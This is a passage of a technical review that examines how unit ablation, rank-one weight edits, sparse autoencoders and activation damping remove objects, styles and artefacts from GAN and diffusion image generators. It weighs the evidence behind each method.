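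The chairs in the table also show a problem with the labels. The segmentation network has separate classes for "chair", "seat" and "swivel chair", and different units match each of them. A search for units that match "chair" may miss a unit that draws only swivel chairs, so some of the furniture that survives may belong to a different class.

The search may also choose the wrong 20 units for removal, because its combined score can favour units that are better at adding chairs. A search scored only on removal might do better, and the improvement might differ between objects.

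Switching off more units would be the obvious test. Larger sets removed more trees from the church pictures, but Bau and colleagues don't report a similar series for chairs or bedroom windows. If switching off 60 or 100 units removed the chairs and left the table and walls intact, the main explanation would be that the original set was too small. If the whole room became distorted before the chairs disappeared, the network's representation of the chairs would be mixed with its representation of the rest of the scene.

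Having many units for an object is also compatible with the learned-choice hypothesis. A generator that must draw a table in every picture may devote more units to tables because getting them right matters so often. The lack of choice would then lead to the large number of units, which would in turn make tables hard to remove by ablation.

### Is the object really still there?

The segmentation network could also make an object seem more resistant than it is. It learned from real rooms, where a dark shape beside a conference table is nearly always a chair. If ablation reduces a chair to a smudge, the network may still label the smudge "chair".

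This could affect how large the measured difference between objects is, but it can't be the main explanation for tables and chairs. Bau and colleagues describe those objects as smaller and less dense, and that should be visible in the pictures without a segmentation network.

The pixel count alone can also overstate how much of a window's description the ablation removed. When a painting replaces a window, the window's pixels count as removed, but the generator still draws a framed rectangle in the same spot. Something in the remaining activations must make such an object likely there.

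Asking people to compare the pictures before and after ablation would resolve most of this uncertainty. They would need three answers for each object (still there, gone, or replaced by something similar), because a yes-or-no answer would not identify cases where a painting replaced the object.

### Can the later layers put it back?

Each layer of the Progressive GAN receives only the output of the layer before it, so information about a window from an earlier layer can't bypass the ablated layer. But a later layer may produce a window from the units that remain active. For instance, the units for curtains and daylight may be enough for later layers to draw a window between the curtains.

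Later layers also have object units. In layer7 of the living-room generator, Bau and colleagues found that 59 of the 256 units match whole objects, including windows, and 48 match parts. Ablation doesn't change the weights of these layers, so if they tend to produce windows in bedrooms, they will still tend to afterwards.

The best evidence that later layers can override a set of units comes from the reverse experiment. Bau and colleagues forced on 20 door units at a single cell of layer4 in church pictures. This often produces a door on a building, especially where there is already a window or brickwork, but not in the sky or on a tree.

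The same intervention adds different doors, each matching its building in size, orientation, material and style. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues mention a heavy door in a big stone wall and a small curtain door in a little hut. Sometimes the units only enlarge an existing door.

The 2020 paper repeats the experiment on a larger scale. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by their IoU with doors and set each to a value that it exceeds only 1% of the time. They tried this at every cell in 10,000 random pictures, for 640,000 insertions in all, and counted the new door pixels. Adding a door to a building was again easy, especially on top of a window, but adding one to a tree or the sky was nearly impossible.

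Whether a door appears therefore depends on both the 20 units and the activations around them, which the later layers combine. In the thesis, Bau describes this as a rule in the model that prevents doors from appearing where they wouldn't make sense.

### Following the door through the layers

To find out what happens to the inserted door, Bau and colleagues compared the activations in every later layer with and without the insertion. Different units have very different typical activations, so they divided each unit's change by the average size of its activations and then took the mean over all the units in a layer:

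change in layer l = mean over units u of ( |r′_u − r_u| / average |r_u| )

r_u is the unit's original activation, and r′_u is its activation after the insertion. If a unit's activations have an average size of 2 and the insertion changes them by 0.1 on average, the unit contributes 0.05.

The small change in layer4 grows as it passes through the network and peaks at layer12. Even there, the average change is a small fraction of the usual activation, since the plot's scale runs only to 0.08. In layer14, the last layer before the one that produces the colours, the effect is stronger when the insertion is near a building and weaker near trees and sky.

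Bau and colleagues also plot the insertions that visibly change the picture separately from those that don't. A difference between the two groups in layer14 is unsurprising, because the network computes the pixels directly from that layer. The earlier layers are more useful, because the first layer at which the two groups differ would be where the surroundings start to determine whether an insertion is visible.

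This measure gives the size of a change but not its content. A large change in layer12 could be a door or a slight shift in the texture of a wall. Following only the units that match doors in each layer would show whether the door is growing or fading.

The 2018 paper describes later layers as able to veto a door, which suggests a mechanism that detects a misplaced door and cancels it. A simpler possible explanation is that the door signal is too weak. When the researchers force on 20 units in one cell of the sky, the cell's other 492 units keep their sky values, and so do the neighbouring cells. Each later value is a weighted sum of many such activations, and the door's share may never be large enough to produce a door. A veto would make the door signal grow at first and then shrink, whereas a weak signal would stay small throughout.

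Bau and colleagues say they can't explain this. They close the paper by asking why a door can't be inserted in the sky and how the generator suppresses the signal in later layers.

The door experiment makes it plausible that later layers could restore an ablated window or chair, but it doesn't show that they do. Inserting a door changes 20 activations in a single cell, while switching off 20 units of layer4 across the whole picture changes 1,280, which is harder for the surrounding activations to outweigh. The activations around a door inserted in the sky also favour more sky, while those in a bedroom would have to favour the particular object that is missing.

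The same tracing method could test this. After switching off the window units in a bedroom generator, researchers could measure the window-matching units in each later layer. If their activations started low and returned to their usual levels, the later layers would be restoring the window. If they were hardly affected even in the next layer, other units in the ablated layer must still carry enough information to generate the window.

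In a small student project, *Analysis of GANs*, Gurnani and Wu tried inserting windows and chairs instead of doors. For each object, they chose the ten units that were most often highly active on it and tested them on ten pictures per scene. In conference rooms, six of the ten pictures gained a bright patch resembling a window or a white canvas. In dining rooms, three gained parts of chairs, such as legs and backs. No restaurant picture gained a chair, although the floor turned to wood in two.

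Gurnani and Wu suggest that chairs are harder to add because their shapes are more complex and varied. The same could make chairs harder to remove, whether or not the generator has learned a choice about them. But people also vary greatly in shape and clothing, and they are easy to remove from conference rooms. The project is also too small to settle much. The two students chose the units by activation rather than by effect, and they judged the results by eye.

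### A bedroom without a bed

A later generator can produce a bedroom without a bed. *BlobGAN* (Epstein, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that turns random numbers into a set of ellipses, or blobs, and then turns the blobs into a picture. The bedroom model uses ten blobs. Each blob has a position, size, shape and angle, along with two lists of numbers that describe what to draw there. The blobs also have a depth order, so one can hide another. A background with its own description lies behind them all.

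The network trains on LSUN bedroom photographs with a discriminator, as in an ordinary GAN, and without labels assigning blobs to objects. After training, one blob mostly controls beds, and others control windows, lamps or paintings.

Removing an object means making its blob transparent. A blob's opacity at a given point is

o = σ(s − d)

where s sets the blob's size, d increases with distance from its centre, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the centre d is 0, so a blob with s = 2 has an opacity of 0.88. Changing s to −10 reduces the opacity to 0.00005, and whatever lies behind the blob takes its place.

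When Epstein and colleagues remove the bed's blob, the bed disappears and the rest of the room stays, although bedrooms without beds are extremely rare in the training photographs. They can remove windows, dressers and nightstands in the same way, or remove everything and leave an empty room, which never appears in the training photographs.

This refutes the strongest version of the learned-choice hypothesis, that a generator can't leave out an object that was in nearly all its training images. It can if its design includes a separate control for that object. But the evidence that beds disappear consists mainly of example pictures, and Epstein and colleagues don't report how often removal fails or how realistic the bedless rooms are on average.

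The result doesn't refute the hypothesis for the Progressive GAN. Removing a blob replaces nearly the whole description of that part of the picture, while switching off 20 units leaves the other 492 in place. The network that draws the picture was also trained on many bare walls and floors, which surround the bed in almost every training picture, so it only has to continue them across the gap.

A comparable test on the Progressive GAN would replace the activations of all 512 units in the cells that contain a chair with activations copied from a patch of empty floor. If the chair disappeared, that would mean the 20 units were too few to remove it. If the chair still appeared, the later layers would have to be generating it from the activations around the replaced cells.

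Epstein and colleagues also tried removing random blobs during training, hoping to make the blobs more independent. This made training worse because some objects must always be present. A kitchen, for example, is unlikely to lack a refrigerator. So the network learned to spread objects across several blobs, which made the objects harder to control.

Some objects probably resist removal because the discriminator gives a low score to images that lack them, such as a kitchen with no refrigerator. Losing one blob does much less damage to the picture when several blobs contribute to the refrigerator than when one blob draws all of it. An object that must always appear therefore ends up spread across several blobs, so removing any one of them doesn't remove the object.

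Progressive GAN training doesn't remove units at random, so the generator isn't under the same pressure. But the experiment shows that having to draw an object in every picture can lead a network to spread the object over more components.

Another result from Epstein and colleagues suggests that beds are closely tied to the rest of the room. They took an object's properties from one picture, applied them to another random room, and measured the realism of the results using FID, where lower is better. The FID was 10.88 for beds, 6.41 for windows and 6.31 for paintings. When they chose rooms that suited the bed, the FID for beds fell to 7.12. Part of the difference between objects may come from size, since a bed fills more of the picture than a painting. But if the rest of the room has to fit the bed, it also contains information about the bed, which later layers could use to draw one after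 an ablation.

### Training with windowless bedrooms

The most direct test of the learned-choice hypothesis would be to train bedroom generators on sets of photographs in which 0%, 5%, 20% and 50% have no window. The sets should be equally large, and the windows should have similar sizes and positions across sets. A segmentation network could sort the photographs, with people checking a sample. Training several generators on each set would show how much the results vary by chance.

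The researchers would then count how often each generator leaves out the window without any intervention, search for its window units afresh, and switch off sets of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. Random sets of the same sizes would serve as controls. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The generator has not learned a choice | Windows are easier to remove when more of the photographs lack them |
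| More than 20 units draw the windows | Larger sets remove the windows that a set of 20 leaves |
| Later layers restore the windows | Window units in later layers become active again after the ablation |
| The segmentation network counts remnants | People see no window where the network labels one |

More than one of these explanations could be true. If windows become harder to remove as they become more common in the photographs, and removing them takes more units, then the lack of choice causes the resistance by spreading windows over more units. If the number of units stays the same but the later layers restore more of the windows, the lack of choice causes it through those layers. If the share of windowless photographs doesn't affect how hard windows are to remove, the lack-of-choice hypothesis is wrong, at least for windows in bedrooms.

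A reverse version could use more ordinary data. Researchers could train a conference-room generator only on photographs that show a window. If the hypothesis is right, the windows should become as hard to remove as the chairs. If they were still easy to remove, the difference between the two scenes would more likely come from properties of the windows themselves, such as their size or position in the room.

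## Is a single unit the right thing to remove?

Bau and colleagues tried to remove the chairs from conference rooms by switching off 20 whole units. But nothing in a generator's training ensures that an object has units of its own. An object can depend on many units. One living-room layer, for example, has dozens for sofas. A unit can also help to draw several unrelated things, and removing an unwanted object from one bedroom also removed a bedside table.

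Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it is active for several unrelated concepts. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) describes such units as part of the core difficulty in removing concepts from diffusion models, but doesn't measure how common they are.

### A concept between two units

Suppose a layer has only two units. At each position, the later layers draw an amount of window equal to half the sum of the two activations and an amount of lamp equal to half their difference. If the activations are 6 and 2, the picture gets 4 of window and 2 of lamp. The table shows what different removals do.

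| Change | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Window | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Unit 1 set to zero | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 set to zero | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 subtracted from both | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Zeroing either unit alone alters both the window and the lamp but doesn't completely remove the window. Zeroing both units removes the window, but also the lamp. Only the last change removes the window and leaves the lamp as it was.

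Raising or lowering two units by the same amount moves the activations along the direction (1, 1). A direction is a list with one number per unit, giving the proportions in which the activations change. A single unit is the special case in which one number is 1 and all the others are 0. A layer with 512 units has 512 of these single-unit directions and infinitely many others.

However, in Bau's test on a classifier, individual units matched far more concepts than random mixtures of units did, so units are not arbitrary directions. The test didn't compare them with the best direction for each concept.

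### Removing printed text from churches

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of removal directly in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. They used a StyleGAN2 trained on LSUN church photographs. Some of these photographs had stock-photo watermarks, and the model sometimes generated similar text across the middle or bottom of its images.

They marked the text in ten generated pictures and ranked the units by how active each was in the marked areas, relative to its usual strength. They then zeroed the top 30 or 60 units. As an alternative, they made a small change to the weights of one layer, which they derived by treating the layer as a memory.

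In this view, the 512 values that enter the layer at one position form a key, k. The layer turns the key into a value, v, which is a pattern of activations for the 3×3 block of positions around it. If the layer has 256 output units, v contains 256 × 9 = 2,304 numbers. The weights form a table W with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, and

v = Wk

This is the ordinary convolution, arranged by input position. This arrangement is useful because similar places in different pictures tend to have similar keys. If the key for "text here" produced the value for a plain wall, the text should disappear from every picture.

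So the task is to give one key, k\*, a new value, v\*, while changing what all the other keys produce as little as possible. The weights that do this with the smallest total squared error are

W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ, where d = C⁻¹k\*

W₀ holds the old weights. C is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys and shows which input values tend to occur together. The list d has 512 numbers, one per input unit, and Λ has 2,304, one per output number. Every row of Λdᵀ is a multiple of d, so the change is rank-one.

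At a position with key k, the layer's output changes by Λ(d·k), where d·k is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the two-unit example, if the window's key is (1, 1) and the lamp's is (1, −1), then C has 2 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so d = (½, ½). This makes d·k equal to 1 for the window and 0 for the lamp, so the edit changes the output for the window's key by Λ and doesn't change the output for the lamp's.

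The matrix C matters when keys overlap. If the second key were (1, 0), d would become (0, 1), which again gives 1 for the window and 0 for the other object. A real layer processes far more than 512 different keys, so some interference is unavoidable.

Real layers also apply nonlinear steps after the multiplication, so Bau and colleagues keep d fixed and find Λ by gradient descent. For the church text, they computed d from the ten marked pictures. They used one picture from which zeroing 30 units had removed a watermark as the target v\*, so the rank-one edit depended on an ablation.

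They counted the visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures:

| Change | Text in the middle | Text at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one change to the weights | 0 | 0 |

In Bau and colleagues' count, zeroing 30 units reduced the number of bottom texts from 26 to 6, although they write that it leaves "much bottom text unremoved". Zeroing another 30 units removed only two more texts and began to change the churches.

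The difference in counts between removing 60 units and making the rank-one edit is small. If the two methods were equally good, four leftover texts would all come from the same method one time in eight. A better argument for the rank-one edit is that it removed the text with few changes to the rest of the picture, but the evidence for this in the experiment consists only of example pictures. The researchers also moved the generator's inputs halfway towards their average, which makes pictures more typical, so the counts may differ across the generator's full range of output.

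In another experiment, Bau and colleagues edited the same generator to draw trees in place of church domes, and measured side effects by comparing the rest of each picture before and after. They used LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is 0 for identical pictures. The rank-one edit turned 48.7% of dome pixels into trees, with an LPIPS of 0.03. When they let the same layer's weights change in any direction, only 41.3% of dome pixels became trees and the LPIPS rose to 0.45. Confining the edit to one layer was therefore not enough to limit side effects; the weights also had to change in the right direction.

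One direction can remove some large objects too. In example pictures, a rank-one edit replaced the main window of a church with a blank wall or a wall with different details. Church windows had been fairly hard to remove from the Progressive GAN by switching off 20 units, which suggests that the difficulty came partly from using units. But the two experiments used different generators, and Bau and colleagues show only the 12 pictures out of 1,000 that best fit the windows they had marked.

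Other objects took more than one direction to remove. Removing trees from in front of buildings took a rank-ten change. A rank-three change removed most glasses from faces, but on some faces it left the side pieces and the distortion from the lenses.

### Learning a dictionary of directions

Rewriting requires someone to mark the unwanted thing first. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network attached to one layer, instead learns thousands of directions, and researchers then look for the useful ones. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model with a U-Net. They attached one to a block of layers that strongly affects objects and the other to a block that strongly affects style.

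Each block produces a 16×16 grid with a list x of 1,280 values at every position. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, computes 20,480 feature activations from x and sets all but about 32 of them to zero. The second half, the decoder, has a direction wᵢ for every feature i and rebuilds the original list as a sum:

x ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i and b is a constant list of numbers. Training adjusts both halves to make the sum as close to x as possible. Because so few features may be active at once, training favours directions that each account for a recurring pattern. Training uses no labels, but the training pictures came from prompts covering every object and style the researchers later removed.

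To find the features for a concept, Cywiński and Deja compute each feature's share of the total activation in pictures with the concept and subtract its share in pictures without it. A feature with 1.5% of the activation in pictures of cats and 0.1% in other pictures scores 0.014. They repeat this at every denoising step and keep the features with the highest scores. They keep one feature per step for a style and an average of 1.9 for an object.

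Cywiński and Deja's suppression goes further than ablation. Wherever a chosen feature's activation is above its overall average, they multiply it by γ, a negative number, times the feature's average activation on the concept. If the average on the concept is 2 and γ is −1, an activation of 3 becomes −6. The decoder then turns the altered features back into a list of 1,280 values. Cywiński and Deja add back the part of x that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, so that only the chosen features change.

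They used γ = −1 for all styles but tuned it between −1 and −30 for each object. Their results therefore show that pushing hard against one or two features can suppress a concept, but not that the concept depends on those features alone.

A classifier judged the pictures on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles:

| What they removed | Target no longer recognised | Others of the same kind still recognised | Other kind still recognised |
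|---|---|---|---|
| A style | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| An object | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

The last column refers to objects when a style was removed, and to styles when an object was removed. Removing objects is less complete and more damaging than removing styles. The first column may also overstate how well removal works, because a picture too distorted for the classifier to recognise counts as a successful removal.

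### Does one feature hold one style?

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested single features in two diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, which can make a picture in one step. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders, each with 18,432 features, on pictures from general prompts.

In their main experiment, a user types a description such as "red dress". For each feature, the method has already collected the 64 image patches that activate it most. A network trained to match pictures with text is used to choose the feature whose patches best fit the description, and the method adds that feature's direction to the activations where the dress appears. This is compared with using a direction that has full information, computed from the difference in activations between the original prompt and one that asks for the red dress.

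Across 1,000 test cases, the single feature improved the match between the region and the description by up to 86% as much as the other direction did. But Xu and colleagues used the same matching network to choose the feature and to score the result, which favours the single feature. They also tried ten strengths for each picture with both kinds of direction and reported the best result.

Their style experiment is closer to removal. For each of ten styles, they chose one feature in much the same way as Cywiński and Deja and reversed its activation. The classifier then failed to recognise the style in 53.8% of SANA-Sprint's pictures and 44.0% of Nitro's. When they used another style's feature instead, the figures were 3.5% and 1.2%, about the same as for unaltered pictures, so the effect depends on choosing the right feature.

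These figures come from the best of 15 autoencoders for each generator, counting only those that kept other styles and objects recognisable at least 90% of the time. The researchers chose these autoencoders using the same pictures they report results on. Without the 90% requirement, suppression can look better than it is. One autoencoder for SANA-Sprint suppressed 89.0% of the target styles, but using the wrong feature still suppressed 49.5%, which means much of its effect was general damage.

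The averages also hide large differences between styles. In SANA-Sprint, removing a single feature suppressed the mosaic style in all 40 test pictures but neon lines in only one. In Nitro, removing a single feature suppressed mosaics in 32.5% of pictures and neon lines in 90%. A style can depend heavily on the chosen feature in one network and hardly at all on the one chosen in another.

Dictionaries trained without labels often split a concept over several features. Cassano and colleagues therefore assign each concept to the feature that scores highest for it. They then continue training with an extra penalty that is large when the concept is in the prompt but its feature is weak. For flowers, the top feature's score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404.

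With one feature per object, they averaged 91.5% over the three measures in the table above, compared with 82.3% when they reran SAeUron. Both methods used Stable Diffusion v1.5 as the generator. Whether a concept has one feature or several therefore depends partly on how researchers train the dictionary, so the count alone is weak evidence of how the generator itself is organised.

### Can these features remove artefacts?

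SAeUron, SAEmnesia and D-Scope suppress objects, styles or nudity, or change attributes such as colour. None of them uses features to repair smears, warped walls or similar faults. The church text is the closest case, but the generator had copied it from photographs, so it was not a drawing error.

Tang, Sinha and Liu (2025), in *How does My Model Fail?*, look for features of faulty pictures. They apply their method, Matryoshka Transcoders, to a separate classifier, not to the generator. The classifier is built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They trained the classifier on 3,410 generated pictures that people had labelled as physically plausible or not, plus 5,000 real photographs.

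A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a later layer from the activations of an earlier one. "Matryoshka" refers to its nested dictionaries, which range from 128 to 2,048 features. A vision-language model then describes what the pictures activating each feature have in common. For 16% of the features, at least 95% of those pictures contained errors.

Even these features may not represent the errors themselves. One is active on tennis scenes where the players have distorted bodies. It could be a tennis feature that looks like an error feature because generators draw tennis players badly. Another responds to hand-drawn styles, which the language model described as implausible.

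The judge receives a picture only after the generator has finished it, so switching off one of the judge's features can't repair the picture. The judge could still help find faulty pictures. Researchers could then train a sparse autoencoder on the generator, look for features that are active mainly in the faulty regions, and suppress them. As a control, they would suppress other, equally active features in the same pictures.

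One reason to doubt that this would work well is that the autoencoder may miss the artefact. In SAeUron, the two dictionaries left 18% and 20% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the method passes this remainder on unchanged. Training gives little weight to rare or weak patterns, so a rare artefact might lie mostly in the remainder, where editing the features would not change it.

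Editing features can also create artefacts. For their example pictures, Cassano and colleagues applied the edit only in the last 25 denoising steps "to reduce artifacts". In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite further work in which Cassano's group found that sparse features are useful for detecting concepts, but that changing them directly can push activations outside their normal range and produce visible faults.

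### What the dictionary misses, and what removal leaves behind

A dictionary also depends on the pictures used to train it. Cywiński and Deja trained one on only half of the 50 styles. Suppression worked 99.8% of the time for the styles used in training and 51.0% of the time for the others. When they suppressed a style left out of training, the classifier recognised the remaining styles in only 67.4% of pictures, so the edits were less precise as well as less effective.

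Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary either. One of the 150 dictionaries in Xu and colleagues' study used only 1.5% of its features, about 280, yet reproduced 99.97% of the variation in a layer of Nitro. Starting training from the average activation instead of zero raised the share of features used to 7.4% with the same accuracy. Xu and colleagues also cite work on language models in which dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting weights learned different features. Someone who finds no feature for an artefact should therefore try several dictionaries before concluding that the generator has no direction for it.

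Even when suppression succeeds, the concept may still be in the network. In SAEmnesia it is, because the generator's weights stay the same and detaching the autoencoder restores the original model exactly. Other methods change the weights. Shi and colleagues audited six erasure methods on 13 concepts and concluded that a concept's absence from a model's pictures does not prove that the model has lost it. They describe their main results as exploratory and leave open how much information about a concept remains.

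A fault that remains in the network but never appears in its pictures is harmless to someone who only wants clean pictures. It matters more to someone who wants to know where the network stores a concept, or whether deleting the neurons thought to produce a memorised image has removed that image from the network.

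## What does ablation show in diffusion models?

Because a diffusion model runs the same units at every denoising step, a unit can matter a lot at one step and hardly at all at another. An ablation result therefore holds only for the steps at which researchers ablated the unit.

### The same neurons at different noise levels

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DiT2MoE*, measured this variation in Qwen-Image-2512, a diffusion transformer with 60 blocks of layers. They wanted to make the network faster by computing only some of its neurons for each token. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values inside a feed-forward network, the part of a block that processes each token separately. The network multiplies the activation h_j of neuron j by a list of weights w_j and adds the result to the block's output. The neuron's contribution at step b is

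q_j(b) = mean of |h_j(x)| · ‖w_j‖ over the image tokens x at step b

where ‖w_j‖ is the length of the list. If that length is 0.5 and the average size of the activation falls from 2 at one step to 0.4 at the next, the contribution falls from 1 to 0.2.

In block 29, with a four-step sampler, Huang and colleagues found neurons whose contributions change substantially from step to step. They chose the plotted neurons for this variation, so the plot doesn't show how common it is. Their faster network, which runs 37.5% of the neurons for each token, provides better evidence that the variation matters. Its GenEval score rose from 0.610 to 0.645 when they multiplied each group of neurons by a learned factor that depends on the noise level. The full network scores 0.756.

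The size of a neuron's contribution is a poor guide to whether the network can do without it. Training could use or drop any neuron outside a core that always runs. It permanently dropped 53% of these neurons, although they had supplied about 42% of the total contribution from outside the core. The network scored 0.645 without them.

Huang and colleagues also tried a plain ablation. They ranked the neurons by an estimate of how much the network's error depends on each one, kept the top 37.5% at every step and removed the rest. The GenEval score fell to zero. Another version kept just as many neurons, but learned which ones to keep and how to scale each at every noise level. It scored 0.601. The comparison shows that a collapse after a large ablation is weak evidence that the network needs more neurons than were kept, though it doesn't separate the benefit of choosing better neurons from the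 benefit of scaling them.

### Damping activations that jump

Lim and colleagues' method, DUNE, uses the sequence of steps to look for artefacts. Earlier researchers had found that the network's output changes abnormally from step to step in regions that turn out badly. DUNE checks for similar jumps in the activations of one deep layer. In a U-Net, this is the layer with the smallest grid. In a diffusion transformer, it is a layer where the tokens exchange information, three quarters of the way through the network.

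In Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a text-to-image U-Net, the layer has 1,280 units on a 32×32 grid. That makes about 1.3 million entries, where an entry is one unit at one position. DUNE first divides the activations h by the noise level σ, which makes values from different steps comparable:

z_t = −h_t / σ_t

It then compares each entry with a running average z̄ of that entry's earlier values. The steps count down, so t + 1 is the step before t:

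Δ_t = log |z_t / z̄_{t+1}|

DUNE flags the 10% of entries with the highest Δ. The running average follows the rule

z̄_t = 0.7 z̄_{t+1} + 0.3 z_t

DUNE finds entries that grow quickly relative to their own past, whatever their size. If an entry has a running average of 2 and a new value of 6, the ratio is 3 and Δ is 1.10. An entry that goes from 0.01 to 0.05 ranks higher, with a Δ of 1.61, even though its values are tiny. An entry that falls from 6 to 2 has a negative Δ, so DUNE is unlikely to flag it.

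DUNE damps the flagged entries and leaves the others as they are. In a U-Net, the damped activation is

ĥ = κnh

where n is the absolute value of the unit's average activation over the grid and κ is a constant, 0.3 for SDXL. If n is 1.5, an activation of 6 becomes 0.3 × 1.5 × 6 = 2.7. In a transformer, DUNE instead moves the activation towards its running average h̄, converted back to the original scale:

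ĥ = κh + (1 − κ)h̄

For PixArt-Σ, one of the two transformers tested, κ is 0.95. The entry that jumped from 2 to 6 has an updated average of 3.2, so its activation drops only from 6 to 5.86, a much smaller change than in SDXL.

All of this happens in the first 40% of the steps, after a short warm-up. Lim and colleagues chose this window because rescaling parts of a U-Net early changes what the picture contains, while rescaling them later mostly changes brightness, tone and edges.

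Because the threshold is a percentage, DUNE flags a tenth of the entries even in a flawless picture. In an SDXL picture with no visible artefact, the flagged entries were spread evenly instead of clustering in one region. DUNE also makes a new selection for every picture and every step, and it may flag a unit in one cell but not in the next, so it doesn't produce a fixed list of artefact units like the one for the bedroom GAN.

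### Fewer malformed hands

Lim and colleagues tested three U-Nets (SDXL, LCM and Kandinsky 3) and two transformers. They measured FID on 5,000 pictures per model. They also ran HADM, an automatic detector of malformed body parts such as six-fingered hands, on 5,000 pictures from prompts about people. Lower scores are better on both. The last column gives the CLIP similarity between the original and altered pictures, where 1 means identical.

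| Model | FID, original | FID, DUNE | HADM, original | HADM, DUNE | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 18.86 | 18.75 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.925 |
| LCM | 22.53 | 22.41 | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.940 |
| Kandinsky 3 | 21.36 | 20.76 | 0.250 | 0.095 | 0.933 |
| PixArt-Σ | 28.75 | 27.80 | 0.316 | 0.254 | 0.952 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 30.82 | 30.67 | 0.294 | 0.283 | 0.988 |

Ablation lowers HADM by about two thirds in the U-Nets, by 20% in PixArt-Σ and by only 4% in Hunyuan-DiT. FID hardly changes, and a difference of 0.11 on 5,000 pictures could easily be chance. HADM could also fall because the altered pictures show fewer hands, so it would help to count hands and faces before and after ablation.

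Three other methods that need no training did worse on SDXL. FreeU, which rescales a U-Net's internal features, raised HADM to 0.351. ASCED, which detects abrupt changes in the network's output and adds noise there, left it at 0.227. PAG, which disturbs the exchange of information between tokens and steers away from the result, lowered it to 0.210. All three worsened FID, by 2.9 to 12.4 points. Lim and colleagues ran these methods at their default settings but tuned DUNE on some of the models in the table.

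In a survey, 50 volunteers also preferred DUNE's pictures 84.7% of the time for bedrooms from an older diffusion model and 83.3% of the time for churches from another.

### Are the flagged entries to blame?

Damping is an intervention, so the fall in HADM is good evidence that changing the deep layer can reduce defects. Whether the flagged entries are the reason is less clear. As a control, Lim and colleagues damped a random 10% of the entries in SDXL. The FID was 18.92, almost the same as the 18.86 for unaltered pictures and 18.75 for DUNE. But the control doesn't include HADM, the measure on which DUNE has its large effect. If damping random entries also removed two thirds of the malformed hands, the detector would add little.

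A second control measures how abruptly the network's output changes between steps. The output changes more abruptly in flagged regions than in random ones, and DUNE reduced this difference by 24.9% in SDXL and 18.1% in PixArt-Σ. Damping random entries had no comparable effect, so damping the flagged entries does steady the output in those regions. The only evidence that the steadier output leads to fewer malformed hands is that the two occur together.

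Lim and colleagues give a mathematical argument as well. Treat the activations as signal plus noise, and suppose the flagged entries hold a share ρ of the signal's energy and a share η of the noise's. Multiplying these entries by κ changes the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of at least

(1 − (1 − κ²)ρ) / (1 − (1 − κ²)η)

With κ = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.3, this is 0.925/0.775, an improvement of 19%. With the shares reversed, the ratio could get worse. The formula explains why damping would help if the flagged entries are mostly noise, but it doesn't establish that they are.

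A similar argument supports the choice of layer. A convolution with weights λ multiplies the strength of independent noise by √(Σλ²), so averaging nine cells with weights of 1/9 cuts it to a third. The two shrinking layers in SDXL have average factors of 0.20 and 0.15, so little of the original noise should reach the deepest layer. A sudden jump there is therefore more likely to be meaningful.

Of the five depths Lim and colleagues tried in PixArt-Σ, only the one at three quarters improved on the unaltered model's FID of 28.75, lowering it to 27.80. The other four gave FIDs between 28.95 and 32.68. They chose the depth by its FID and then reported the same FID as the main result, so part of that gain may be luck.

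Even with better controls, the jump in activations could be an effect of the artefact rather than its cause. A sixth finger may begin to form in an earlier layer and make activations in the deep layer jump. Damping those activations may then interrupt the finger's formation without correcting the earlier layer. Lim and colleagues write only that the jumps are "strongly associated" with artefacts. A stronger test would copy the jumps from a flawed picture into a clean one and see whether a defect appears.

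In the random control, damping half of all entries in SDXL's deepest layer raised the FID only to 20.59 and left the content of the pictures largely intact. If an attempt to remove a bed by ablation in that layer failed, the bed's description might have reached the output through the U-Net's skip connections, which the Progressive GAN lacks.

### One unit in 1,536

DUNE looks for entries that grow quickly. Other research examines a handful of units, found in many diffusion transformers, whose values are nearly always far larger than all the rest. Researchers call these values massive activations.

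*Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found massive activations in the same few units at every position in the picture. In Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), where each token has 1,536 units, they occur in unit 810. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 they occur in unit 676 out of 2,432, and in Flux they occur in units 154 and 1446 out of 3,072.

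Each block of such a network adds its result D to the values it received, after multiplying every unit by its own scaling factor α:

new z = z + αD

The network computes α from the step and the prompt. Gan and colleagues found that α peaks at the same unit as the massive activations. In SD3, the activation stayed close to 150 across 1,000 prompts but grew steadily as the noise fell. Because the last steps of diffusion fill in fine detail, the researchers suspected that these units affect detail rather than content.

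To test this, they set the massive units to zero in the output of one block and let the remaining blocks run. They then compared each altered picture with the unaltered one for the same prompt, using four automatic scores. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the altered picture scored better, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Score | What it rates | Share won |
|---|---|---|
| Clipscore | Match with the prompt | 0.512 |
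| Blipscore | Match with the prompt | 0.462 |
| HPSv2.1 | Likely human preference | 0.028 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | Visual appeal | 0.078 |

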